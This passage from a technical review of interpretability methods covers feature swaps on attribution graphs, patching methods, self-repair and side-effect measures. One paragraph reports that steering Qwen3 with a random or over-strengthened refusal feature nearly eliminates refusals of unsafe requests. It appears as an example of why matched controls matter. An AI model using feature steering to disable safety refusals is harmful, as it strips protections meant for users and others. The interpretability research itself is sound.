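Here h is the activation, the two columns of V are the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", c contains the activation's coordinates along those directions, and σ exchanges the two coordinates. The rest of the activation does not change. In its basic form, the exchange has no strength to tune because it uses the coordinates the activation already has.

The researchers counted how many targets reached the model's top five answers after the swap. They used only targets that had started outside the top ten, because edit A, which removes the first choice, could not bring such a target to the top. With the token directions, 88 percent of targets reached the top five. A second version started from a full vector for each concept, recorded when the model was about to answer "Tell me about" that concept. The researchers split this vector into a part built from 16 token directions,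 which held only 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size, so the size of the edit cannot explain why the first part succeeded in 59 percent of trials and the remainder in 5 percent.

These rates are partly a product of the method, because the directions it uses are ones that raise a token's output. The top-five threshold is also lenient. It counts a target in fifth place the same as one in first, so a swap can succeed without changing the text the model generates.

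### A swap experiment with controls

Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran the largest test of feature swaps on attribution graphs in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They made 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. The questions came from four domains, and each took two steps to answer.

| Domain | Question | Intermediate step | Pairs |
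|---|---|---|---|
| USA | Capital of the state containing a city | State | 2,450 |
| Books | Author of the book with a character | Book | 90 |
| Products | Founder of the company that makes a product | Company | 132 |
| Paintings | First name of a painting's painter | Painter | 90 |

To group the features, Birardi and Paulo had a language model write four or five short test prompts for each question and recorded where each feature was most active. One feature, for example, peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt and on "is", "the" or "as" in the others. In each case "capital" comes next, so they label the feature "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector for the word "is". Fixed rules assign every feature a role and a name in this way, and features that share both form a supernode.

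For each swap, they multiplied the source features' contributions by −2 and the target features' contributions by 20, let the model recompute its attention, and had it generate ten tokens. A swap counted as a "hit" if the target answer appeared in those tokens. Each swap could edit the features of the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state), the answer (the capital), or any combination.

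They compared the labelled features with two controls. The first control edits random features, with the same number in each layer as the labelled edit, drawn from outside all the supernodes for the relevant concepts. The second ignores the labels and edits the features with the most influence in the attribution graph. It takes them in order until their total influence equals that of the labelled edit:

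K = smallest number such that influence(1) + … + influence(K) ≥ total influence of the labelled features

The success rates, in percent of pairs, were as follows.

| Domain | Labelled features | Random, matched for count and layer | Matched for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labelled features did better in every domain, and by a very wide margin for states and books. Paintings are the only domain where chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.23). The influence control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs there, and on those pairs the labelled features scored 16.1 percent against the control's 7.1. For products, the labelled features scored 50.0 percent in the direct comparison with the influence control instead of 41.7, although both figures are for 132 pairs.

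### Which measures separated the labels from chance?

Birardi and Paulo scored the same runs in several ways, so their data show how well each measure distinguishes labelled features from random ones. These are the US results at the default strengths, with all three groups of features edited, before selecting the best result.

| Measure | Labelled | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer suppressed | 92.8% | 83.4% |
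| Target's logit overtakes the original's at some position | 98.2% | 69.2% |
| Target appears in the text | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Median rank of the target | 5 | 566 |
| Mean margin over the best other capital | +2.86 | −2.31 |

Random features suppressed the original answer almost as often as the labelled ones did, and more often in the other three domains. They also put the target ahead of the original answer in most runs. In those runs, the target usually overtook an answer that the edit had suppressed, while hundreds of other tokens stayed ahead of it, as happened with Sacramento in edit A. Reporting only that the target beat the original answer in 98 percent of swaps would make the result sound excellent, but random features also put the target ahead in 69 percent.

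Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that multiplying enough of the source features by a negative number removes the old answer, whatever those features represent. The freed probability can then go to any token in the vocabulary, so producing a specific new answer requires features that encode that answer.

The margin over competing answers separates the two groups better, but it has a weakness of its own. Birardi and Paulo define it as

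margin = max over the ten tokens of (logit of the target − highest logit of any other answer in the domain)

The target needs to rank above the other names on a short list of authors or founders at only one of ten positions. It can rank above the other founders on the list even when the model is about to write something that isn't a name. After a search for the best strength, random features had a positive average margin in Books, Products and Paintings, although the target appeared in at most 7.6 percent of those cases.

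Another of Birardi and Paulo's measures separated labelled features from random ones in the US domain but barely did so in Books. Among swaps in which both answers' logits had fallen but the target's had fallen less, they counted how often the target's logit later rose above its unedited value. In the US domain, this happened in 92 percent of cases with labelled features and 29 percent with random ones. In Books, the figures were 92 and 89 percent. They attribute the high rate with random features to the small number of distinctive authors in Books, among whom almost any large disturbance raises the target's logit, and they stopped using the count as a main measure.

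They also sorted the swaps by whether each answer's logit rose or fell at the first generated token. They wanted the target to rise and the original to fall. With the best choice of features for each US pair, this happened in only 34.9 percent of pairs, and 80 percent of those were hits. So about 28 percent of all pairs had both the wanted change and a hit, compared with a total hit rate of around 70 percent. More than half of the hits must have come about another way, for example with both logits falling. Only differences between logits affect the output, so a fall in both is not a fault in itself, but it makes these hits harder to interpret than the total hit rate suggests.

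KL divergence was useful mainly for ruling swaps out. In 30 US runs, Birardi and Paulo found no hits where KL was 12 or more. At a KL of 12, the edited model makes the unedited model's likely tokens about 160,000 times less probable, on a geometric average, so a value this high is a sign that the edit has wrecked the output. A lower KL doesn't mean that the swap worked, since only 7 of the 19 runs below 12 were hits.

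### What counted as a hit

The paper's results table describes a hit as a text that contains the first piece of the target's name, but the scoring rule is broader. A swap counts if the full name appears anywhere in the ten tokens, if the first piece of text the model writes is part of the name, or if any substantial word of the name appears. Birardi and Paulo arrived at this rule by reading outputs that a stricter rule had scored as misses. Most were correct answers that came one token late or in a different spelling, such as "Saint Paul" for "St. Paul".

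These are good reasons, but the rule no longer measures the top token, because the target can appear after several other words. In a swap from Georges Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Claude Monet's *Water Lilies*, the probability of "Claude" barely reached 6 percent, and "Georges" remained the most likely token. Birardi and Paulo themselves call this a hit in name only. "Claude" was also already the third most likely token before the edit.

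They point out that they scored every condition by the same rule, which makes the comparison with the controls mostly fair, but a loose rule can still favour the labelled features. Taken literally, the rule counts "Oklahoma" as a hit for Oklahoma City, and an edit that amplifies Oklahoma features is far more likely to produce that word than a random edit. Few US capitals contain the name of their state, so this can't account for much of the difference.

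Some edits that count as misses partly succeed. A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced the text "Kansas is Hutchinson". The edit seems to have changed the state, but Hutchinson isn't the capital of Kansas. In a swap from Windows to the Oculus headset, the model produced "Rift", the name of the product, instead of Palmer Luckey, the founder. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features labelled as the company represent its products. In both cases, the wrong answer is more informative about what the features represent than the score is.

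Other misses have little to do with the swap. Swaps almost never produced certain capitals, such as those of Nevada, Maine and Vermont, probably because the unedited model often fails to rank them first even when asked directly. The success rate would be easier to interpret if it covered only targets for which the unedited model answers the ordinary question correctly.

### Seven variants and a search over strengths

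The 72.8 percent success rate for US states is the rate after selection. For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features: the city, state and capital individually, two at a time, and all together. They counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. If none did, they searched for a strength that worked. The table shows how the success rates, in percent, rose across these steps.

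| Domain | All three groups, default strength | Best single combination for all pairs | Best of seven for each pair | After the search over strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 31.4 | 43.6 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| Books | 6.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Products | 23.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Paintings | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 18.9 |

If one combination is fixed in advance, the method's success rate on a new pair of states is likely to be nearer to 44 percent than to 73. For Books, most of the gain comes from leaving out the features of the character, a choice that holds for nearly all pairs. For US states, choosing the combination separately for each pair adds another 26 points.

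Selection also raises the number of accidental successes. If an irrelevant edit has a probability p of producing the target, the chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Random features succeeded in 4.6 percent of runs on the US states. At that rate, at least one of seven tries would succeed about 28 percent of the time. The labelled side had seven candidates to choose from, while the random control had only three tries per pair, each with its own search over strengths. Birardi and Paulo still describe the comparison as symmetric because both sides report their best result. Even so, 28 percent is far below the 73 percent that labelled features reached, and a single fixed combination of labelled features reached 43.6 percent, against 4.6 percent for a single random set. Selection therefore inflates the US result but doesn't fully account for it. It could account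 for much more of the Paintings result, where the rates are low and the samples small.

The random scores are inconsistent. The paper reports a success rate of 4.6 percent per try but 0.7 percent for the best of three, and the best of three cannot succeed less often than the average try. If the 4.6 percent figure is right, the best-of-three rate should be between 4.6 and 13.8 percent, depending on how often the successful tries fall on the same pairs. The labelled features would still succeed far more often than random ones, but by a smaller ratio than 72.8 to 0.7.

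The search over strengths begins with seven values from 0.1 to 20 and stops at the first hit. If none works, it finds the interval where KL rises fastest and tries six more values there. Successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the default of 20. When Birardi and Paulo tried 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses, they gained no hits. For swaps towards Oklahoma, the default often made the model begin with a fragment of computer code, and lowering the strength to 5 turned 37 of 42 misses into hits. So a miss at one strength is weak evidence against a label. A hit after up to 13 further attempts is also weaker evidence for the label than a hit at a strength chosen beforehand.

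The obvious remedy is to choose the combination and strength on some pairs and test them on others. The US results suggest this would work reasonably well, because the best combination depended mainly on the target state and often worked for many different source states. For example, a researcher could choose the settings for California using ten source states and report the success rate on the other 39.

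### Dallas as the target

Only the Dallas prompt has a public, hand-labelled graph, so Birardi and Paulo used it to compare automatic groups with human ones. They swapped each of the other 49 states to Texas and counted the states for which at least one attempt produced "Austin". They suppressed the same source features in every condition and varied only the features they amplified.

| Amplified features | Successful source states, of 49 | Average number of features per attempt |
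|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |
| 10 most influential | 3 | 10 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 200 |

The automatic and human groups did about equally well, although the human groups needed only a small fraction of the features. The paper's main text calls the condition with no successes a random control. According to the appendix, it used the human features with shuffled labels, so different features counted as "Texas" or "Austin". This is a good test of the labels because it allows the same seven combinations and the same search. However, the shuffled groups had less than a third of the influence of the correct ones (0.004 against 0.014 per attempt), and this weaker influence may explain part of the failure.

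An earlier version of this experiment shows how much the choice of combinations can matter. The most influential features kept their automatic labels, and Birardi and Paulo could pick the best of the seven combinations for them too. The top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63, 69 and 82 percent of the source states. When they amplified each set as a whole, without labels or combinations, the rates fell to 6, 12 and 2 percent. They regard the second version as the fair one because the control in the first also benefited from the labels they were testing.

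But the second version removes the control's labels and also cuts its tries per pair from seven to one, while the automatic groups keep their labels and all seven tries. A cleaner control would divide the most influential features into three arbitrary groups and try all seven combinations. The shuffled human labels come closest to this, and their complete failure suggests that the number of tries is not the main reason for the difference.

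### What a matched control rules out

Birardi and Paulo's random control makes it unlikely that just any edit of this size in these layers would produce the target, and the influence control makes it unlikely that editing the strongest features in the graph would be enough. Neither control matches the labelled edit in every respect. The influence control reached its total with far fewer features than the labelled edit. The random sets matched the size of the edit that used all three groups, but a smaller combination gave the best result in 85 percent of the successful US swaps.

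On the Dallas graph, about 90 percent of the 21 most influential features belong to the automatic supernodes for concepts such as Texas and Austin. The influence control's failure is therefore also weak evidence about whether unrelated features could produce the answer. It does show that influence alone is a poor guide to which features a swap should use.

Features for a different state, such as Oregon, would be a more demanding control than a random set because they would resemble the California features much more closely in role and layer. If the Oregon features produced "Salem" and never "Sacramento", while the California features did the opposite, then neither the size of the edit nor the mere presence of state features could explain the answer.

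Controls matter most when an intervention is predicted to make something disappear. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make Qwen3 models refuse requests. Without steering, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 68.5 percent of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a test set of safe and unsafe prompts. Adding the chosen refusal feature raised this to 95 percent, while adding a random feature lowered it to 2.3 percent. On a second set of harmful instructions, the random feature lowered the refusal rate from 76 percent to 1.2 percent.

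If a researcher had started with that random feature and labelled it "compliance with harmful requests", the collapse in refusals after adding it would look like strong evidence for the label without a second random feature for comparison. He and colleagues interpret the collapse as general disruption. Their scoring makes this plausible because they count a response as a refusal only if it contains one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so garbled text counts as compliance. At high strengths, the chosen refusal feature also reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero.

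The increase to 95 percent is better evidence for the chosen feature, because the random feature produced no similar increase. In the US swaps, too, random features easily removed the old answer but almost never produced the intended new one. A matched control therefore matters more when an edit only removes a behaviour than when it produces a specific, unlikely answer. He et al. report only one set of random-feature results for each model, so their data do not show how much the effect varies between random features.

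This kind of control doesn't test isolation, because it compares only the effects on the intended output. Copying the entire activation from the Oakland prompt would probably count as a hit and outperform the random features, just as an edit that changed only the state would.

The most successful combination for US states edits the state features and also amplifies the features for the new capital, so it can succeed without the model retrieving the capital from the state. Editing the state features alone, which is closest to the swap on the Dallas prompt, succeeded in 24.1 percent of pairs.

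## Do the intermediate features respond as the circuit predicts?

A circuit predicts more than the model's final answer. The edges in an attribution graph also imply whether a later feature should rise, fall or stay the same when an earlier one changes. If a swap produced the expected answer, "Sacramento", but the "say a capital" features collapsed, the edit probably worked in a way the circuit doesn't describe. Some editing methods guarantee part of the predicted response, which makes this check less informative.

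### Constrained and iterative patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, which complicates editing it. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the MLP at layer 3 may respond to the output of layer 2. If a researcher changes both contributions during an ordinary run, layer 3 reacts to the edit at layer 2 and also receives its own edit, which counts the feature's effect twice.

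Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the model normally and record its feature activations, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a factor M for the feature's activation a, and a range of layers in which to apply the edit.
3. For every layer ℓ in the range, they calculate a new MLP output from the recorded one:

   y_new(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

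Here d(ℓ) is the direction that the feature writes to layer ℓ.
4. They fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, so no layer in the range can react to the edit in another.
5. They let the model compute the MLPs after the range as usual, keep attention patterns at their recorded values, and measure the later features and the logits.

Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range as the edit takes effect. It includes the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks. But it has to convert activations into features and back at every layer, and errors from these conversions can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph's edges because it changes less at once.

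A third method, direct-effects patching, edits the chosen features and freezes all the others. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) offers all three methods.

| Method | Features inside the edited range | Later features |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | Cannot pass on the effects of the edit | Respond |
| Iterative patching | Respond | Respond |
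| Direct-effects patching | Frozen, except the edited ones | Frozen |

The library uses iterative patching by default, so two people who make the same edit can get different intermediate responses if only one changes this setting. The library returns the new feature activations along with the logits, so users can check the intermediate responses without another run.

### Which responses does the method guarantee?

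With attention frozen, the direct influence of one transcoder feature on another is linear. If the edge from feature s to feature t has weight A, multiplying the activation of s by M changes the input to t by

Δh = (M − 1) · A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "Texas" feature supplies 3 of the 4 units of input to "say Austin". Reversing its sign (M = −1) lowers the total input by 6, to −2, and "say Austin" switches off. But the researcher could have calculated this from the graph without running the model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such direct effects are nearly certain to agree with the graph, and completely certain if the edited range of layers ends at the target feature's layer.

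The informative predictions are about effects more than one step downstream of the intervention. If A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, then inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically. The effect on C and the token depends on the real model's later layers, which the graph only approximates. A researcher who reports that "every downstream feature moved as predicted" should therefore say how many of those features were more than one step away.

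Freezing attention also leaves out every effect that works by changing which tokens the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. Their graph showed the model copying the "B" from the letter next to the correct option, but not how it identified that option, because that step was in the attention patterns. A run with frozen attention will miss the effect of an edit that works by redirecting attention to another option. Birardi and Paulo let the model recompute attention in their swaps, so their success rates include such effects.

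### An acronym and a basketball player

In Ameisen and colleagues' first test, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path for each of the last three words. The "Digital" features promote a group of features (a supernode) for saying D in the first position, and the "Analytics" features promote a supernode for saying A in the second position. Both paths contribute to the "say DA_" supernode. They reversed the sign of each supernode in turn. Suppressing a word's features weakened the supernode for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

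The weakening of a word's own letter is almost guaranteed, so the response of "say DA_" is better evidence, to the extent that the effect reaches it through the single-letter groups. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the range of layers that lowered the answer's logit most. The effect sizes are therefore best cases, though this choice is less likely to explain which groups responded.

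Most of the influence of "Analytics" passes through groups in layer 13 and later. Under the constraint, extending the edited range past layer 13 should therefore weaken the effect on the answer, because those groups have less opportunity to respond. An edit can seem to fail because its range includes the layers that would carry its effect.

The second test uses "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the same model completes with "basketball" at 65 percent confidence. One path in the graph runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from Michael Jordan to features related to basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group of features strongly affected the answer's logit but affected the other group less, as we would expect from two parallel paths.

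A prediction that a feature will stay the same is informative only if the edit could have changed it, which is true of only half of this result. The model reads from left to right, so features on the word "sport" cannot affect features on the earlier word "Jordan", and that half was almost bound to happen. Suppressing Michael Jordan could have disrupted the features for "sport", but it mostly didn't.

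### Why 36 + 59 became 98

The third test concerns addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In its graph, one path handles the last digits: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 (labelled "_6" and "_9") activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum from features such as "about 30". The paths combine to give 95.

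When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "_6" features, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. One appealing explanation is that, without the 6, the model added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18, then kept 9 as the tens digit and wrote 8 as the last digit.

By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology, and the first result could have matched its explanation by chance. There are nine wrong last digits, so a random one would match a specific prediction one time in nine. But the 9 + 9 explanation could be chosen after seeing the answer. An answer of 99 could have been explained by counting the missing 6 as zero, and 93 by saying that reversing the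 sign turned 6 into −6. With three explanations available, a random wrong digit would fit one of them a third of the time.

The evidence supports separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size, but not the more detailed claim about adding 9 to itself. In both answers, the last digit changed while the tens digit stayed at 9, as the graph predicts if the paths are separate. In the reverse edit, suppressing the approximate-size features weakened the size path and left the last-digit path unchanged.

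### Does the effect pass through the intermediate step?

An intermediate feature can respond as predicted and still have no part in producing the answer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, address this problem while asking whether language models plan ahead. They require two things of an internal representation before they call it a plan for some word t, given an input of n tokens:

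- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at a later position n + k, where k > 1.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to produce words before t that make t fit.

A model that plans to write "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" first. By contrast, a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If removing that representation prevents the later "Austin", the representation meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

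Qwen-3 14B, an open model, chose "an" in over 80 percent of the cases that called for it, while the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". In the 14B model's graphs, planning features such as those for "accountant" activate "say a/an" features, which promote the article. Setting the planning features to zero lowered performance on the "an" examples. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved performance on "an", while multiplying random features did not. Neither edit to the planning features had much effect when the correct article was "a", perhaps because the model chooses the more common article by default.

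These results leave open a simpler mechanism, in which the "accountant" direction directly raises the logit of "an" and the "say a/an" features merely become active alongside it. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the benefit must pass through other features. The test froze all of those features at once, so it can't show that the "say a/an" group is responsible, though the graph makes that group the obvious candidate.

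The same test would also work for the Dallas prompt. If California features still produced "Sacramento" with every later feature frozen, they would be promoting the name directly, and the lookup in the graph would not be necessary for the answer.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and does no planning. A fixed phrase is much less plausible in Hanna and Ameisen's sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the model has to choose "is" before giving the number. The evidence for longer plans is weaker. When completing rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones rarely shaped the rest of the line around it.

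### How well do graphs predict effects in the real model?

Case studies can only test a few edges. For a broader measure, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigns. Influence adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A contains the absolute edge weights, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The Spearman correlation between influence and actual effect, which compares their rank orders, was 0.72. So the graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which others.

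This figure doesn't show whether a feature rises or falls, because both quantities are unsigned. A rank correlation can also hide large errors in size, so a graph that ranks its edges reasonably well can still be a poor basis for predicting how far "say Sacramento" will rise. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports broadly comparable agreement in a related test on an image generator. Among pairs of features with low or middling predicted influence, however, pairs with similar predictions could differ in their actual effects by a factor of ten or more.

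Ameisen and colleagues then made the same change in the real model and in the corrected copy that the graph describes, and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two shifts of equal size at that angle would also have an error of 0.4, so the early disagreement may be mostly about direction. Over more layers, the direction got gradually worse, while the error in size could become very large, possibly because the copy does not recalculate the normalisation that keeps the real model's activations within bounds. Attention was frozen in both models, so these figures exclude errors from attention.

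These results only partly support the claim that the replacement model is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the original model. Predictions about the next step are more trustworthy than predictions about steps many layers later, but constrained patching guarantees much of the agreement at the next step. The case studies probably worked better than these averages suggest because they tested only whether whole groups of features moved in the right direction.

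### A transcoder can skip a step

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce identical lists by different procedures. Training rewards a transcoder for matching outputs, regardless of the procedure it uses.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen in a tiny hand-built network whose mechanism is known. The network calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Its first layer calculates the two XORs and its second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, removing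 the single second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

The training objective encourages this shortcut. Once a feature is active, letting it write to additional layers adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds more. Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained to imitate one layer each did not show this imbalance. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

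In the discussion of the work, one reader argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two circuits can produce the same output for every input and still work differently, just as there are several ways to multiply. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit an intermediate step, because they can't use the graph to edit a step it leaves out.

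Constrained patching could fail to reveal such a skipped step. In the XOR network, an edit that covers both layers fixes both outputs at values calculated from the transcoder, so the result will agree with the transcoder's graph. If the edit covers only the first layer, the real second layer recomputes its output, and the answer changes even though the graph predicts no change. Repeating an edit with a shorter range therefore helps check whether the graph has left out a step.

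### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

A large response in an intermediate feature may also have little effect on the model's computation. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each position and set the rest to zero. In the main example, from Pythia-70M, the SAE keeps 16 of 32,768 features. A feature just below the cutoff can jump from zero to a substantial activation after a tiny change in its score.

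Zeroing one feature changed which features the SAE selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A standard attribution graph holds this selection fixed. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new scores and selects the top features again. On the main pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

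Li then put the predicted activations back into the model and measured how well they predicted the effect of each edit on subject-verb agreement. Here the ranking reversed:

| Prediction | Mean error in the change of logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The SAE's error term explains this. When features enter or leave the selection, their combined contribution changes 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation does. In an actual run, the error term changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the error term at its old value, so the excess remained. The margin graph correctly predicted which features would switch on, but the SAE's cutoff caused much of that switching.

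This result comes from one task on one small model, and the problem is far milder for SAEs without a fixed number of active features. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every feature with a positive score, the standard graph's error was 0.075. But the features in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders also switch on at a threshold, so they could show similar jumps. When an intermediate feature appears or disappears after an edit, it is worth checking whether its score changed a lot or just enough to cross the threshold.

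### Self-repair

Conversely, an edit can remove something important but barely change the output, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, though the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between heads.

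Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for a removed component are usually already active in the unedited model, where they work against that component, rather than backups that switch on after the removal. Removing the component also removes what triggers their opposition, which looks like a repair.

Their evidence comes from four models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Rather than simply deleting this core, the team set its activation to a mixture of its values on a statement and on the statement's false or true counterpart:

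a(λ) = ½(1 + λ) · a_original + ½(1 − λ) · a_counterpart

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 its signal is reversed. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Instead, the contribution E of most later components followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

When γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning its support for the verdict grows as the core's signal shrinks. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values between them fairly well.

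Ahmad and colleagues present this as a single explanation for self-repair, but the evidence so far does not establish that. They chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsehood, and in a second task, on GPT-2 Small, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the line. Counterweights still change how to interpret an intermediate response. Suppose the Texas features add 3 to Austin's lead and a counterweight subtracts 1. Removing the Texas features takes away the 3 but also stops the counterweight from subtracting 1, so the lead falls by only 2. The counterweight's shift towards "Austin" might look like a failed prediction, although it was part of the original mechanism.

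*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to measure how much a given component u compensates for the removal of a set S:

repair(u | S) = m(S removed) − m(S removed, u frozen at its original output)

If performance m drops further when u is frozen at its original value, then u was compensating for the edit. The same test could show why the model still answers "Austin" on the Dallas prompt after a researcher suppresses Texas. If a later feature is compensating, freezing it will lower Austin's lead. If the answer comes from the direct shortcut between Dallas and Austin, freezing that shortcut will change nothing, because it was already giving the same support before the edit.

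## How are effects on other features and other behaviours measured?

An edit can produce the expected answer and the predicted intermediate responses and still have effects that nobody checked for. It may change the activations of features unrelated to the concept. It may also change what the model writes about another subject or make it worse at another task. Researchers have to check for both kinds of effect before claiming that a swap changed only the state, because one can occur without the other. Later layers can cancel a change in a feature before it reaches the output, and an edit can alter behaviour through the part of the activation that the features don't capture.

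### Counting the features that change

To find internal effects, a researcher runs the model on the same text with and without the edit, and converts the activations at a later layer into features both times. The change in feature j is

Δuⱼ = uⱼ(edited) − uⱼ(unedited)

A layer can have tens of thousands of features, so the changes need a summary. Two useful ones are their breadth and their size:

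breadth = number of features for which |Δuⱼ| > τ

size = √(Σⱼ Δuⱼ²)

The threshold τ excludes changes that seem too small to matter. Suppose one edit changes a single feature by 3, and another changes 900 features by 0.1 each. Both have a size of 3. With a threshold of 0.05, their breadths are 1 and 900. With a threshold of 0.2, they are 1 and 0, so the second edit appears to have no side effects.

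Some other features should change when the state is swapped, because they represent things that depend on the state. A count of changed features includes these expected changes as well as any damage. Nobody can write out a causal model's prediction for every feature in a layer, but comparing activations on ordinary prompts can help. If a feature has the same activation on the Dallas and Oakland prompts but changes after the swap, the change is probably off-target. A change that also appears between the two prompts is harder to classify, because the prompts differ in city as well as state.

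### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring the spread for every feature takes many runs. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict it from properties that can be calculated without steering, using 300 SAE features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan took a set of Wikipedia texts and added the feature's direction to the activation at the last token of each text. The feature was highly active on some of the texts and inactive or barely active on others, and the rest were random.

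Two measures describe the result:

stability = average over texts of cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ_mean)

collateral = (average number of later features with |Δuⱼ| > 0.05) / (average length of Δℓᵢ)

Here Δℓᵢ is the list of changes in all the logits on text i, and Δℓ_mean is the average of these lists. A stability of 1 means the edit changes the logits in the same direction on every text. The collateral measure counts changes only within a fixed panel of frequently active features at a later layer, so it misses any effect on rarely active features. Dividing by the effect on the logits prevents a feature from scoring well just because steering with it does very little.

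Low stability may reflect a feature's function rather than a defect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes features whose function stays the same across texts while the information involved differs, and calls this role "pointer-like". For example, a feature that makes the model repeat an earlier name would promote "Mary" in one text and "Alice" in another.

There is a reason to expect side effects to be predictable. For a small edit,

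Δuⱼ ≈ α · (gⱼ · d)

where d is the added direction, α is the intervention strength, and gⱼ is the gradient of later feature j with respect to the edited activation. An edit changes many later features if d overlaps with many of these gradients. Duan used simpler properties as stand-ins for this overlap: how close d is to the directions of other features (its "crowding"), how often the feature is active, which features tend to be active with it, and how d would change the logits if it went straight to the output. A linear regression on these properties then ranked features outside its training set.

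In a second test, Duan used such predictions to pick features that should steer cleanly and others that should not, then steered with both groups on new texts. For GPT-2 Small, Duan picked the features using only their geometry.

| Model | Correlation with stability | Correlation with number of features changed | Stability: clean / messy picks | Collateral: clean / messy picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
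| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
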